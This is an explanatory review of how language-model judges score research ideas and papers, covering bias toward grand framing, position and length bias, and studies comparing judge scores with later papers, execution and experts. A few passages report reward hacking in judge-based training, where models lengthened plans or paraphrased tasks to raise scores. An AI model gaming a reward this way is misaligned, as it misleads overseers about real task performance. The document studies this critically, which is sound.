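# How reliably language models judge scientific quality: biases toward grand framing, and how to measure and correct them

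## How a language model is used to grade scientific work

A language model, the kind of program that runs today's chatbots, learns from very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Since about 2023, researchers have also used language models for grading, by giving the model a piece of writing and some criteria and having it return a score. This is called LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model), and a model used this way is called a judge. Judges mostly graded chatbot answers at first. They now also grade science, from bare research questions to finished papers, inside automated research systems and alongside human reviewers. Computing time, money or a place at a conference may depend on the score, so it matters how much the score reflects the science and how much it reflects the writing.

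### What a judge receives and returns

Here is a complete research idea, invented as an example: "Mix crushed oyster shell into the soil of greenhouse tomatoes. Grow 200 plants with the shell and 200 without it for one season, and compare how many develop blossom-end rot, a disorder caused by a shortage of calcium."

Someone who wants a language model to grade an idea puts the idea into a prompt, the text that the model receives. The prompt usually assigns the model a role, names the criteria and describes the points on the scale. *More Than Can Be Said* (2026), a benchmark for systems that look for research ideas before anyone has posed a question, tells its judge model to act as a tough but fair paper reviewer and to score novelty, feasibility and impact from 1 to 5. A novelty score of 1 means that all key aspects exist in prior work, 2 means a small variant, 3 means a new recombination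 or an incremental update, and 4 means a new aspect. A score of 5 means that the idea opens a new research direction or suggests a paradigm shift.

Given this prompt and a request for an overall score, a judge might give the tomato idea 2 for novelty (growers already add calcium to soil), 5 for feasibility, 2 for impact and 2 for overall quality, with a sentence or two of reasons for each. The first three scores average 3, but the overall score can differ because the judge gives it separately. The wording of the scale favours texts that claim a paradigm shift, which an author can do in one sentence, over texts like the tomato idea that make no such claim.

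Prompts differ a good deal. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) uses one prompt to score validity, feasibility, significance and clarity from 1 to 10, with an instruction to leave novelty out of the significance score. It scores novelty with a separate prompt that includes related papers for comparison. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) also supplies related work. Supplying these papers makes sense because an idea's novelty depends on what has already been published, and a model's knowledge of the literature stops at its training cutoff.

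A language model that judges whole papers returns something closer to a referee's report. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built the AI Scientist, a system to produce machine-learning papers from start to finish. It includes an Automated Reviewer that follows the guidelines of the NeurIPS conference. The reviewer scores soundness (whether the methods and evidence can support the conclusions), presentation, contribution, overall quality and its own confidence. It also lists strengths and weaknesses and recommends acceptance or rejection. The system collects five such reviews and has the model write a final decision from them.

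In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) replace the scale with a checklist. They extract ten requirements from a published paper and have a judge check a research plan against each one. The judge counts a requirement as met only if it finds that the relevant part of the plan breaches none of seven general guidelines, such as "No overlooked flaws". The score is the share of requirements met. In their early experiments, this produced better-grounded scores than asking the judge for a number directly.

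### Scoring items alone or side by side

All of these are forms of standalone scoring, in which the judge grades each item on its own. This takes little compute and allows a fixed threshold. But the scores bunch together, which makes it hard to choose among items. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) had three judges rate research ideas and found that the ratings clustered around the upper middle of the scale.

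In comparative scoring, the judge compares two or more items and ranks them or picks a winner. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) use a round-robin, comparing every idea with every other and scoring each by the share of its comparisons it wins. Four ideas need six comparisons, and an idea that beats two of the other three scores 0.67. They argue that choosing between two ideas is easier than scoring one alone, because there is no universal criterion for judging a single idea.

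That seems right, but pairwise comparison has drawbacks. Comparing every pair of forty ideas takes 780 comparisons. A win rate also doesn't show how good the ideas are overall, since the best of forty worthless ideas can still win every comparison. And one of the two texts has to come first, which affects the judgment.

### Questions, ideas, proposals and papers

A research question, such as "Does crushed shell reduce blossom-end rot?", gives a judge little to check beyond how it compares with the literature and whether the answer would matter to anyone. An idea adds a suggested method. A proposal adds the experimental plan, with the number of plants, the controls and the way of counting rotten fruit, so a judge can work out whether the experiment could answer the question. A paper adds results, which a judge needs to assess whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

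A longer text gives a language model more evidence, but also more to verify. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) notes that a full idea may sound novel, but judging it properly often requires checking its method, feasibility, experiments, baselines and likely impact. People find ideas hard to grade too. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, cite a blind study by Si and colleagues in which experts agreed on 56.1% of idea rankings, when chance would give about 50%. Agreement among reviewers of complete papers was 66.0% at one conference and 71.9% at another.

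The biggest gap in grading an idea from its description is that nobody has yet tried the idea. *Priced Guidance* (2026) points to later work by Si and colleagues on an "ideation–execution gap", in which ideas from language models held up less well once people carried them out. Li and Chen tested whether a judge can detect any of this from the text. For each of 26 early versions of real ideas, they paired the next version, which the human authors went on to carry out, with a quick language-model rewrite that nobody had tested. The judge read only the texts, in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times. On overall quality, it preferred the human version in 13 pairs and the rewrite in 10, with 3 undecided. The human versions led 19 to 3 on novelty, but the rewrites led 16 to 8 on feasibility. The sample is small, and since no one carried out the rewrites, some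 may have been good ideas. Still, a description of an idea evidently gives little indication of whether the idea has been tried.

### Where judges are in use

Automated research systems use judges to drop weak ideas before spending computing time on them. Judges also supply rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned a high reward. For a mathematics problem, the reward can come from an answer key. A research plan has no answer key, so the judge's score is used instead. Goel and colleagues trained a model this way, and human experts preferred its plans to those of the untrained model for 70% of research goals. The plans also grew much longer during early training runs, since a longer plan meets more items on a checklist, and the team had to cap their length. *Debate as Reward* (2026) reports more than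 fifty versions of the judge's prompt and numerous forms of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a simpler loophole in earlier checklists, whose makers drew the task and the criteria from the same passage, so a model could score by paraphrasing the task.

Peer review is the third setting. The AAAI-26 conference added a labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers, according to *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of surveyed ICML 2026 reviewers who were banned from using language models admitted to using one.

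### Inconsistency, bias and invalidity

A score can go wrong in ways that call for different remedies, and people often run them together.

A judge that scores the tomato idea five times might give it overall scores of 2, 4, 3, 2 and 4. This inconsistency can happen because language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

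Now suppose the judge gives the idea 3, 3 and 3. Someone adds the sentence "This could transform global food security", and the scores become 4, 4 and 4. The scores are still perfectly consistent, so repeating the judgement will not remove the extra point, even though the new sentence changes nothing about the plants. This is bias, because the score depends on an irrelevant feature. Here that feature is framing, which is how a text presents its contribution, including the novelty, scope, confidence and importance it claims.

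A judge's scores are invalid if they don't track quality. Suppose experts rank five ideas A, B, C, D, E from best to worst, and the judge ranks them B, D, E, A, C. The judge may give the same ranking every time, whatever the wording, and its scores would still be invalid. In the extreme case, a judge that gives every idea a 3 is consistent and unaffected by wording, but its scores can't be used to tell good ideas from bad ones.

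Norman and colleagues found that a model can judge consistently and still be biased by the order in which it sees the answers. They gave 21 models pairs of chatbot answers in both orders. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means that it always gives the same verdict when a comparison is repeated. On that measure alone, it would have ranked among the best judges. But its position bias, the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons won by the answer in a given position, was 0.192. The answer in one position therefore won about 69% of the time, when a fair judge would have split the wins evenly.

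### Rank correlation

To measure how well a judge's order matches another order, researchers use rank correlation. It runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (exactly reversed). The common version, Spearman's, takes each item's rank in both lists, squares the difference *d*, and adds up the squares. For *n* items without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

In the example above, the experts rank A first and the judge ranks it fourth. The difference is 3, and its square is 9. The five squares add up to 22, so ρ = 1 − 132/120 = −0.1. A judge that ranked the ideas B, A, C, E, D would only have swapped two neighbouring pairs, so its squares would add up to 4 and ρ would be 0.8.

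That 0.8 is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because a random ordering of five items scores at least that high about one time in fifteen. Rank correlation also ignores the level of the scores, so a judge that scores every item two points too high can have a perfect correlation and still pass weak work.

Accept-or-reject verdicts need a different measure, and plain accuracy can mislead. Lu and colleagues compared their Automated Reviewer with actual conference decisions on papers from 2017 to 2024. It was right 65% of the time, and so was a rule that rejects every paper. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on accepted and rejected papers. On this measure, the Automated Reviewer scored 0.69 and the rule scored 0.50.

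### Known biases of judges in general

Most evidence on bias comes from language models grading chatbot answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) credits Zheng and colleagues (2023) and Wang and colleagues (2024) with early work on position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the order. Other studies from those years documented length bias, a preference for longer answers, and self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own text. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) adds that judges can also favour text from other models in their family.

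Position bias has shrunk in some models but not in others. Norman and colleagues measured a position bias of 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.125 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 0.083 for the much newer GPT-5.4. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark in several languages, judges on average favoured the first slot on every criterion and in every language.

The two studies seem to disagree about length bias. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. *PRIMEAPE* found that GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, both of which are among those 21 judges, favoured longer answers by 11.3 and 9.9 points more than people did. The studies used different tasks and measures, and Norman and colleagues warn against taking their result as proof that length bias is gone. Length bias is therefore worth measuring again when grading research plans.

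Self-preference is the hardest of these to measure. As *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a model may rank its own text first simply because the text is better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, avoids mistaking quality for self-preference by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. If outside judges place an answer third on average and the model that wrote it places it second, the difference of one rank counts as self-preference.

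### What to check the scores against

To call a judge biased or invalid, we need a better reference standard to compare it with, and science has no complete one. Li and Chen observe that awards, citations and acceptance reflect a paper's execution, writing, timing and authors as well as its idea, and that they arrive months or years late. Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, call human experts the gold standard but also slow, costly and subjective.

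| Reference standard | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings | What specialists think of the same text | What happens when someone carries the idea out |
| Acceptance | A decision on a finished paper | The merit of the idea apart from its execution and writing |
| Citations and awards | How a research community received the work | Sound work that few people noticed |
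| Later publications | Which directions researchers pursued and published | Good ideas that nobody took up |
| Running the experiment | Whether the idea worked | Whether it mattered; fields where tests are slow or costly |
| Flaws planted on purpose | Whether the judge notices a known defect | Merit, and any kind of flaw that nobody thought to plant |

The choice of standard also shapes what a judge learns. Tong and colleagues trained their judge on pairs of papers from the same field and year, treating the more cited paper as the right answer. The best version chose that paper 82.7% of the time. In their printed example, the judge weighs the breadth of the topic and its "citation momentum". Those are sensible grounds for predicting citations, but they have little to do with whether the paper's conclusions are true.

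## Do judges overrate grand ideas? Checking scores against later research

The claim that judges overrate grand, vague ideas and underrate specific ones rests largely on one small study from March 2026. *HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) had a language model write research ideas from literature published before June 2023, then checked which ideas resembled papers published over the next 30 months. If an idea later appears in a well-received paper, someone other than the judge thought it was worth pursuing.

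### How HindSight scores an idea

Jiang used Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to write 20 ideas on each of ten AI topics, such as hallucination and image generation. For ten of the 20 (the "retrieval ideas"), the model read a published paper, picked out an open problem and proposed a method, looking up other papers from before June 2023 as it worked. For the other ten, it received only the topic's name and a general request for an idea.

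The 27,589 later papers came from Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific literature. A program called SPECTER2 converted each idea and each paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts on related subjects get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how alike two lists are, with 1 as the maximum. For each idea, Jiang took the 20 most similar papers and kept any with a similarity of at least 0.96. This threshold is less strict than it sounds, because SPECTER2 similarities between AI texts mostly range from 0.91 to 0.98.

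Each later paper *p* has an impact score:

*h*(*p*) = 0.6 × *ĉ*(*p*) + 0.4 × *v*(*p*)

Here *ĉ* is the paper's citation count, rescaled from 0 for the least-cited paper in the collection to 1 for the most-cited, and *v* is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 if it didn't. An idea gets the *h* of its highest-scoring match, or 0 if it has no match.

One retrieval idea proposed an adapter for controlling image generation with several kinds of input. It matched *IP-Adapter* (2023), which describes a small add-on that lets an image generator take a picture as its prompt alongside text. The similarity was 0.977, above the threshold, and the paper had 1,397 citations. If citation counts in the collection ranged from 0 to 10,000, *ĉ* would be about 0.14, and *h* would be 0.484 if the paper appeared at one of the seven conferences or 0.084 if it didn't. If the idea also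 matched a paper with 50 citations from one of those conferences, that paper's *h* would be 0.6 × 0.005 + 0.4 = 0.403, nearly five times the 0.084 that *IP-Adapter* would get without a conference appearance.

The figure of 10,000 is invented, but the real scores have the same imbalance. About 8% of the collection appeared at the seven conferences, so the conference term adds about 0.08 × 0.4 = 0.032 to the average impact score. That average is 0.03, so citations contribute almost nothing. For most ideas, the HindSight score mainly depends on whether at least one match appeared at a leading conference. This favors ideas on crowded subjects, whatever their merit, because they have more matches. If matches were random draws from the collection, an idea with 20 matches would have an 81% chance of having at least one conference paper among them, compared with 8% for an idea with one match.

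### The judge's scores and the later papers

The judge was Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Jiang chose a model from a different family than the generator to avoid self-preference. The judge scored every idea from 1 to 10 on novelty, feasibility, expected impact and overall quality, and Jiang averaged the scores from three runs.

| | Retrieval ideas | Ideas without retrieval |
|---|---|---|
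| Judge: overall | 7.44 | 7.40 |
| Judge: novelty | 6.68 | 7.11 |
| Judge: expected impact | 7.87 | 8.17 |
| Judge: feasibility | 7.68 | 7.09 |
| Ideas with at least one match | 81% | 42% |
| Mean HindSight score | 0.297 | 0.119 |

The two overall scores are practically the same. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two kinds of idea really scored alike, is 0.584. The HindSight scores differ by a factor of 2.5 (p < 0.001), but that factor depends on the similarity threshold. It is 1.1 at 0.93, where nearly every idea matches something, and 3.8 at 0.965.

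Jiang then compared the judge's ratings with the HindSight scores among the 100 retrieval ideas. The rank correlation for novelty was −0.29, so ideas the judge rated more novel tended to score lower against the later papers. The correlation was also negative for expected impact (−0.22), but it was positive for feasibility (0.25) and close to zero for the overall score (−0.08). Among the ideas without retrieval, no correlation was distinguishable from zero.

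To see where the two measures disagreed, Jiang split the ideas at the median of each.

| Group | Retrieval ideas | Ideas without retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| High on both | 17 | 6 |
| "Hidden gems": high HindSight score, low judge score | 23 | 13 |
| "Overhyped": low HindSight score, high judge score | 26 | 34 |
| Low on both | 34 | 47 |

Jiang's example of a success on both measures is the image adapter, which the judge scored 7.67 overall. The example of a hidden gem is an idea for making image generators more efficient by chaining models together and training smaller models to imitate larger ones. The judge gave it 7.33, and it matched a paper with 53 citations, apparently *Make a Cheap Scaling* (2024), which reuses a low-resolution image generator in stages to produce larger pictures. The overhyped example, a game-theoretic framework for alignment in systems with several AI agents, scored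 8.0 and matched no paper. Jiang describes the overhyped ideas as "grand but vague", full of "holistic frameworks" and "unified approaches", and concludes that judges reward novel framing.

### Why this is weak evidence about framing

The sizes of the four groups are what chance would produce, so they aren't evidence of two distinct kinds of misjudged idea. Of the 100 retrieval ideas, 40 had high HindSight scores and 43 had high judge scores. If the two scores were unrelated, 40% of the 43, or 17, would be high on both. Another 23 would be high only on HindSight, 26 would be high only with the judge, and 34 would be high on neither. Jiang reports exactly these counts. A judge whose scores are unrelated to HindSight is still a bad judge by this standard, but the counts don't show that it favors grand ideas.

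The examples are also weak evidence. The judge returns whole numbers, so averages of 7.67 and 7.33 mean that its three scores added up to 23 and 22. The hidden gem and the success therefore differ by one point in total across three runs, at a temperature setting that makes the scores vary. Jiang also describes the 26 overhyped ideas as scoring zero, but only 19 retrieval ideas went unmatched, so at least seven of the 26 matched a later paper.

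The negative correlation with novelty is better supported. Jiang tested eight correlations, so a p-value should be below about 0.006 to be as strong as 0.05 would be in a single test. The p-value for novelty, 0.003, meets that threshold, but those for feasibility and expected impact don't. However, a judge that measured novelty perfectly would also give scores that correlate negatively with HindSight. Most papers extend existing work, so an idea far from the literature of early 2023 would usually be far from the literature of 2024 as well, and would match less of it. Jiang concedes that the method rewards conformity and may undervalue ideas that open new directions, but still interprets the correlation as a fault in the judge.

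The prompt makes this worse by defining novelty as originality beyond incremental extensions, so a judge that gives a small, well-aimed improvement a low novelty score is following instructions. A low overall score for such an idea would be a better reason to criticize the judge, but the overall scores hardly correlated with HindSight in either direction.

A vague proposal, such as one for a "holistic framework", lacks the named methods and tasks that fill a real abstract, so its similarity to any one paper may stay under 0.96 even if researchers later built such frameworks. The retrieval ideas each started from a published paper and probably picked up its vocabulary, which would bring them closer to other papers on the subject. Some of the gap between 0.297 and 0.119 may come from these differences in wording. Jiang also never measured how grand or vague any idea was. To show that framing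 raised the judge's scores, Jiang would have needed to reword ideas without changing their content.

Later research also leaked into Llama-3.3-70B's training text, which ran to December 2023, six months past the cutoff. Jiang calls those six months a safety margin, but a leak is ruled out only if training stopped before the later papers appeared. *IP-Adapter* came out in August 2023, so the model may have been trained on the paper that its most successful idea "anticipated". Both kinds of idea came from the same model, so the leak doesn't by itself explain the difference between them, though reading a related paper might help a model recall what came next.

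In HindSight, one judge scored 200 ideas and gave those written without literature higher scores for novelty and expected impact. Its overall scores didn't predict which ideas would resemble later papers. It's plausible that ambitious wording contributed to these results, but HindSight can't show whether it did.

### Other tests against later papers

Nobody seems to have repeated HindSight with other judges, but several groups have used later papers or citations in related ways.

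Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) partly avoid the vocabulary problem in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*. For each proposal, they retrieve the ten most similar later papers, have a language model rate how well the proposal agrees with each, and keep the highest rating. They trained models to write proposals from 2024 papers and tested them against papers from 2025. For the largest model, the score rose from 63.0 to 69.7 out of 100. Researchers who compared 60 pairs of proposals blind also preferred the trained model's proposals to the untrained model's more often than the reverse, on soundness, excitement and overall quality. So agreement with later papers seems to track something experts value.

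A judge also rated the trained model's proposals higher, at an average of 3.42 out of 5 against 3.15 for the untrained model's. Wang and colleagues asked it whether the resources existed, whether the method suited the task, and whether the experiment did. The judge did better than Qwen3-32B did in HindSight, perhaps because these fairly narrow questions give ambition less chance to affect the score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their standard, which favours mainstream and incremental work.

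Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, tried to find out whether unmatched ideas are usually bad or overlooked. They had six language models write more than 90,000 proposals from literature up to the end of 2025, then compared these with papers from 2026. A judge checked separately for matches in problem, motivation, approach and research plan. The proposals often matched real papers on problem and motivation, but very rarely on approach or research plan. Eleven reviewers then assessed 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without being told which was which.

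| Average score out of 100 | Proposals that matched a paper | Proposals that matched none |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 45.5 | 45.1 |
| Feasibility | 66.2 | 61.5 |
| Expected success | 54.2 | 46.6 |
| Overall rating | 39.2 | 37.9 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than missed opportunities. The fall in expected success supports this and fits Jiang's reading of the overhyped ideas. But the overall ratings barely differ, each column covers only 48 proposals, and the reviewers could only predict success because nobody had carried out the proposals. They also correctly guessed 86% of the time that a proposal came from an AI, which may have influenced their predictions.

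Another result counts against using matches to rank models. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six, matched the most human ideas, but reviewers gave it by far the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got the highest rating, 46.9, and matched far fewer ideas. This may be because a general statement of a problem agrees with many papers. If so, vagueness can help a proposal under one matching method and hurt it under another.

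With citations, nobody has to decide what counts as a match. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) extracted the goal and the idea from computer science papers, left out the results, and asked models to place each idea in one of five classes by citations per year. The lowest class covers papers with less than about one citation every three years, and the highest starts at 40 a year.

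GPT-5's answers had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the real classes, GPT-4o's 0.35, and those of Qwen3-8B, a smaller relative of Jiang's judge, 0.07. GPT-5 may have recognised some of the famous papers, so 0.40 could be flattering. Even so, a finding about one judge evidently doesn't carry over to others. (Kale and colleagues also trained a judge on citations, which did much better.)

The models' errors by class are more informative than the correlations, because errors on the lowest class can only be overestimates and errors on the highest only underestimates. GPT-4o overrated the least-cited ideas by 1.95 classes on average, which looks like the generosity Jiang complains of. GPT-5 overrated them by only 0.66 but underrated the most-cited ideas by 1.79. Qwen3-8B's errors, from the lowest class to the highest, are 3.01, 2.01, 1.00, 0.00 and 1.00, as if it put practically every idea in the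 second-highest class and so overrated weak ideas whether or not they were grand.

Still, citations and conference acceptance record how other researchers received a paper. To learn whether an idea works, someone has to carry it out.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

The best evidence of this kind comes from a pair of studies at Stanford. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 paid researchers in natural language processing each wrote one idea about new ways of prompting language models. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model from Anthropic, wrote ideas on the same topics. It drafted 4,000 per topic, but only about 200 of those were distinct, and a judge ranked the distinct ideas by comparing them in pairs.

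Si and colleagues tried to limit differences in framing. Every idea followed the same template, which included a step-by-step experiment plan, example test cases and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and the first author checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test, experts did no better than chance at telling the rewritten human and AI ideas apart.

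Then 79 researchers reviewed the ideas blind. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The overall scores were close, at 4.85 and 4.68. The reviewers seemed to care most about whether an idea was exciting. Across all the reviews, the overall score had a correlation of 0.85 with excitement, 0.73 with novelty and 0.10 with feasibility. So a preference for novelty over practicality isn't unique to language models. The model judges that Si and colleagues tried did no better than the human reviewers. The best of them picked the higher-rated ideas 53.3% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

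In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to turn 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas into projects. Each researcher chose some topics and received an idea at random, without learning whether a person or a model had written it. They spent 103 hours on average, and could adjust the experiments but not the proposed method. Each wrote a four-page paper and submitted it with the code. Then 58 reviewers scored the projects blind on nearly the same form as before, and each project received four or five reviews.

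| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After execution, the AI ideas' scores fell by between one and two points on every measure. The human ideas' overall score fell by about 0.6, and their other scores hardly changed. The difference between the two drops is statistically significant on all four measures (p-values from 0.001 to 0.025). The human ideas scored higher on every measure after execution, but with 43 projects that lead could be chance. Si and colleagues can therefore say with some confidence that the initial reviews overrated the AI ideas, but with much less confidence which kind of idea was better in the end.

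Worse execution by the researchers probably doesn't explain why the AI ideas' scores fell further. Reviewers rated the code equally good for AI and human ideas, and the projects about equally faithful to the original plans. The researchers made a similar number of changes to the plans, 2.9 per human idea and 3.1 per AI idea. In six AI ideas but no human ones, they replaced a proposed human evaluation with automatic scoring to save time and money. One of the six, about prompts that take on different cultural roles, had called for ratings by native speakers of several languages. A reviewer of the idea called this a potential major contribution, and a reviewer of the finished project marked it down for lacking human evaluation. But when Si and colleagues removed all six ideas from the analysis, the scores of the remaining AI ideas still fell further than those of the human ideas.

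The bigger change was in the evidence reviewers had. Before execution, many reviewers assumed the method would work and scored the idea on that basis. Afterwards, reviewers could see results, and they also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable metrics and high computing costs that earlier reviewers had mostly overlooked.

The fall in novelty is odd, because the methods hadn't changed. Part of the first novelty score may have been a response to the pitch. It's also possible that disappointing results dragged down every other score, since in the second round the overall score correlated highly with all the rest. The data can't separate these. Either way, vagueness is a poor explanation for the fall as a whole. The template forced the AI ideas to be detailed, and they were longer than the human ones, at 1,186 words against 902. Some of the detail was hollow, though. One AI idea called for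 a dataset that turned out not to exist. (A participant did find one assigned idea too vague to carry out without inventing the method, and Si and colleagues dropped it from the study.)

### First impressions of single ideas

The ranking of the ideas changed after execution, as did their average scores. For the AI ideas, the rank correlation between scores before and after execution was 0.08 for novelty, 0.11 for effectiveness, −0.39 for excitement and −0.09 for the overall score. For the human ideas, the four correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.18.

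The correlation of −0.39 falls just short of statistical significance, which with 24 ideas requires about 0.40 in either direction, so it doesn't prove that exciting ideas do worse. Both sets of scores are also noisy, because experts disagree so much about ideas, and noise pulls correlations towards zero even when real quality persists. A larger study might find that first reviews have some predictive value. In this one, choosing the ideas with the best first reviews would have worked about as well as choosing at random.

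Those were people's first impressions. The execution study didn't compare a model judge's scores with the outcomes, though a model judge had helped choose the AI ideas. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested models more directly. Each model was given two competing ideas for the same goal, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and had to pick the one that did better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of early 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even when they could look up related papers. Models have improved a great deal since, so this result is weak evidence about the best judges of late 2026. It does suggest that the judges in most published studies of idea quality couldn't foresee results.

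All the ideas in the Stanford studies concerned prompting, which needs little equipment, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model. No direct replication with newer models or in another field seems to exist. One would cost less now, at least for AI research, because models can run the experiments. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), three models each proposed 50 ideas, then wrote and ran the code for them. A large share of the ideas ran successfully, and each model's best idea beat the starting solution. Execution is therefore a practical reference standard where a benchmark can measure success, but it doesn't help much with ideas whose value lies in explaining something, or with slow experiments such as growing tomatoes for a season.

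Testing an idea takes the least work when someone has already run every experiment. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, used two published tables of such results. One lists how well every neural network in a small family of designs performs. Language models proposed claims of a fixed form, that some change to the design helps more under one condition than otherwise, and the table showed whether each claim was true. Yang and Shi then had a model repeatedly revise the instructions and workflow for proposing claims to raise a judge's combined score for novelty and quality. The judge's scores rose for all three models that proposed claims, on both tables, but the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%.

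Yang and Shi had registered this prediction in advance, though it concerns a single revised workflow. Any search for novelty can be expected to lose some truth, since surprising claims are more often false. But half of the judge's score was meant to reward quality, and it didn't prevent the loss. Every claim also had the same form and named a specific change and condition, so vagueness couldn't explain why a claim matched or failed to match a table. The main objection to HindSight therefore doesn't apply here, and the judge still gave higher scores to claims that were more often wrong.

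## Checking novelty scores against experts

Most tests of language-model judges use expert ratings as the reference standard because experts can rate an idea as soon as it is written. Waiting for later papers takes years, and running experiments takes months. A fair comparison gives the experts and the judge the same items and the same criterion, and hides from both which items a model wrote. It also needs at least two experts per item to show how much experts disagree. If they disagree often, a judge that disagrees with one of them hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

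### Research questions in RQ-Bench

In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria ran this comparison on research questions. Their benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions from 746 well-cited computer science papers published in 2025 and early 2026. Authors rarely state their question in one sentence, so language models reconstructed each one from the paper's contributions and the gaps in earlier work that its authors had pointed out. People checked 50 questions and agreed that the papers addressed all 50.

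Six models then read the earlier work behind each question, without seeing the paper, and wrote five questions of their own. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored all the questions from 0 to 3 on three criteria. Originality measures how far the framing goes beyond the earlier work, and gap addressing measures whether the question targets a real gap in it. Non-obviousness runs from 0, for the next experiment any reader would propose, to 3, for an angle that nothing in the earlier work suggests.

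The judges scored each question alone, then scored the authors' question and a model's five questions side by side. A model won a comparison if both judges scored at least one of its five questions above the authors' question. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best.

| GPT-5.5 against the authors | Standalone: win / tie / loss | Comparative: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Non-obviousness | 27.2% / 59.1% / 13.7% | 49.1% / 36.8% / 14.1% |
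| Originality | 38.4% / 44.3% / 17.3% | 46.0% / 37.8% / 16.2% |
| Gap addressing | 53.2% / 45.7% / 1.1% | 63.4% / 33.1% / 3.5% |

On non-obviousness, the share of losses hardly changed between the two formats. Seeing the questions together mostly turned ties into wins for GPT-5.5.

Sinhahajari and colleagues then gave two experts 50 of the comparisons, each between the authors' question and GPT-5.5's best question. The experts judged non-obviousness by the same rubric, without knowing which question was which.

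| Preferred on non-obviousness | GPT-5.5's question | Authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

### The advantage of five attempts

GPT-5.5 had five attempts in each comparison and the authors had one. If all six questions were equally good and a judge ranked them without ties, one of GPT-5.5's questions would come first five times in six, or 83% of the time. This is roughly what happened across the whole benchmark, where Gemini gave GPT-5.5 the win on non-obviousness in 79.3% of side-by-side comparisons and a tie in 12.4%.

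The win rates alone therefore can't show that judges overrate a model's questions. The experts' verdicts are better evidence, because if choosing the best of five questions helped GPT-5.5, it should have helped with the experts too, and they still preferred the authors' question. Choosing the best of five probably does exaggerate the disagreement between judges and experts, though. The top score reflects both quality and luck, and if the judges' scores were used to pick the question, as seems likely, that luck raises its results with the judges but not with the experts.

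The authors' questions also had an advantage, because the models that reconstructed them had seen the finished papers, so some of the questions contain part of the answer. One question is how a particular kind of reward model could improve a technique for speeding up text generation, which is what the paper proposed. GPT-5.5 saw only the earlier work and had instructions not to bring in outside themes. This difference may have made the authors' questions seem less obvious to the experts, but it doesn't explain why the judges, who saw the same questions, tended toward the opposite view.

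### How much agreement is more than chance

Fifty comparisons is a small sample. Expert 1 preferred the authors 39 to 7, a margin far too large to be luck. Expert 2 preferred them 28 to 19, and coin flips would produce a margin at least that large about a quarter of the time.

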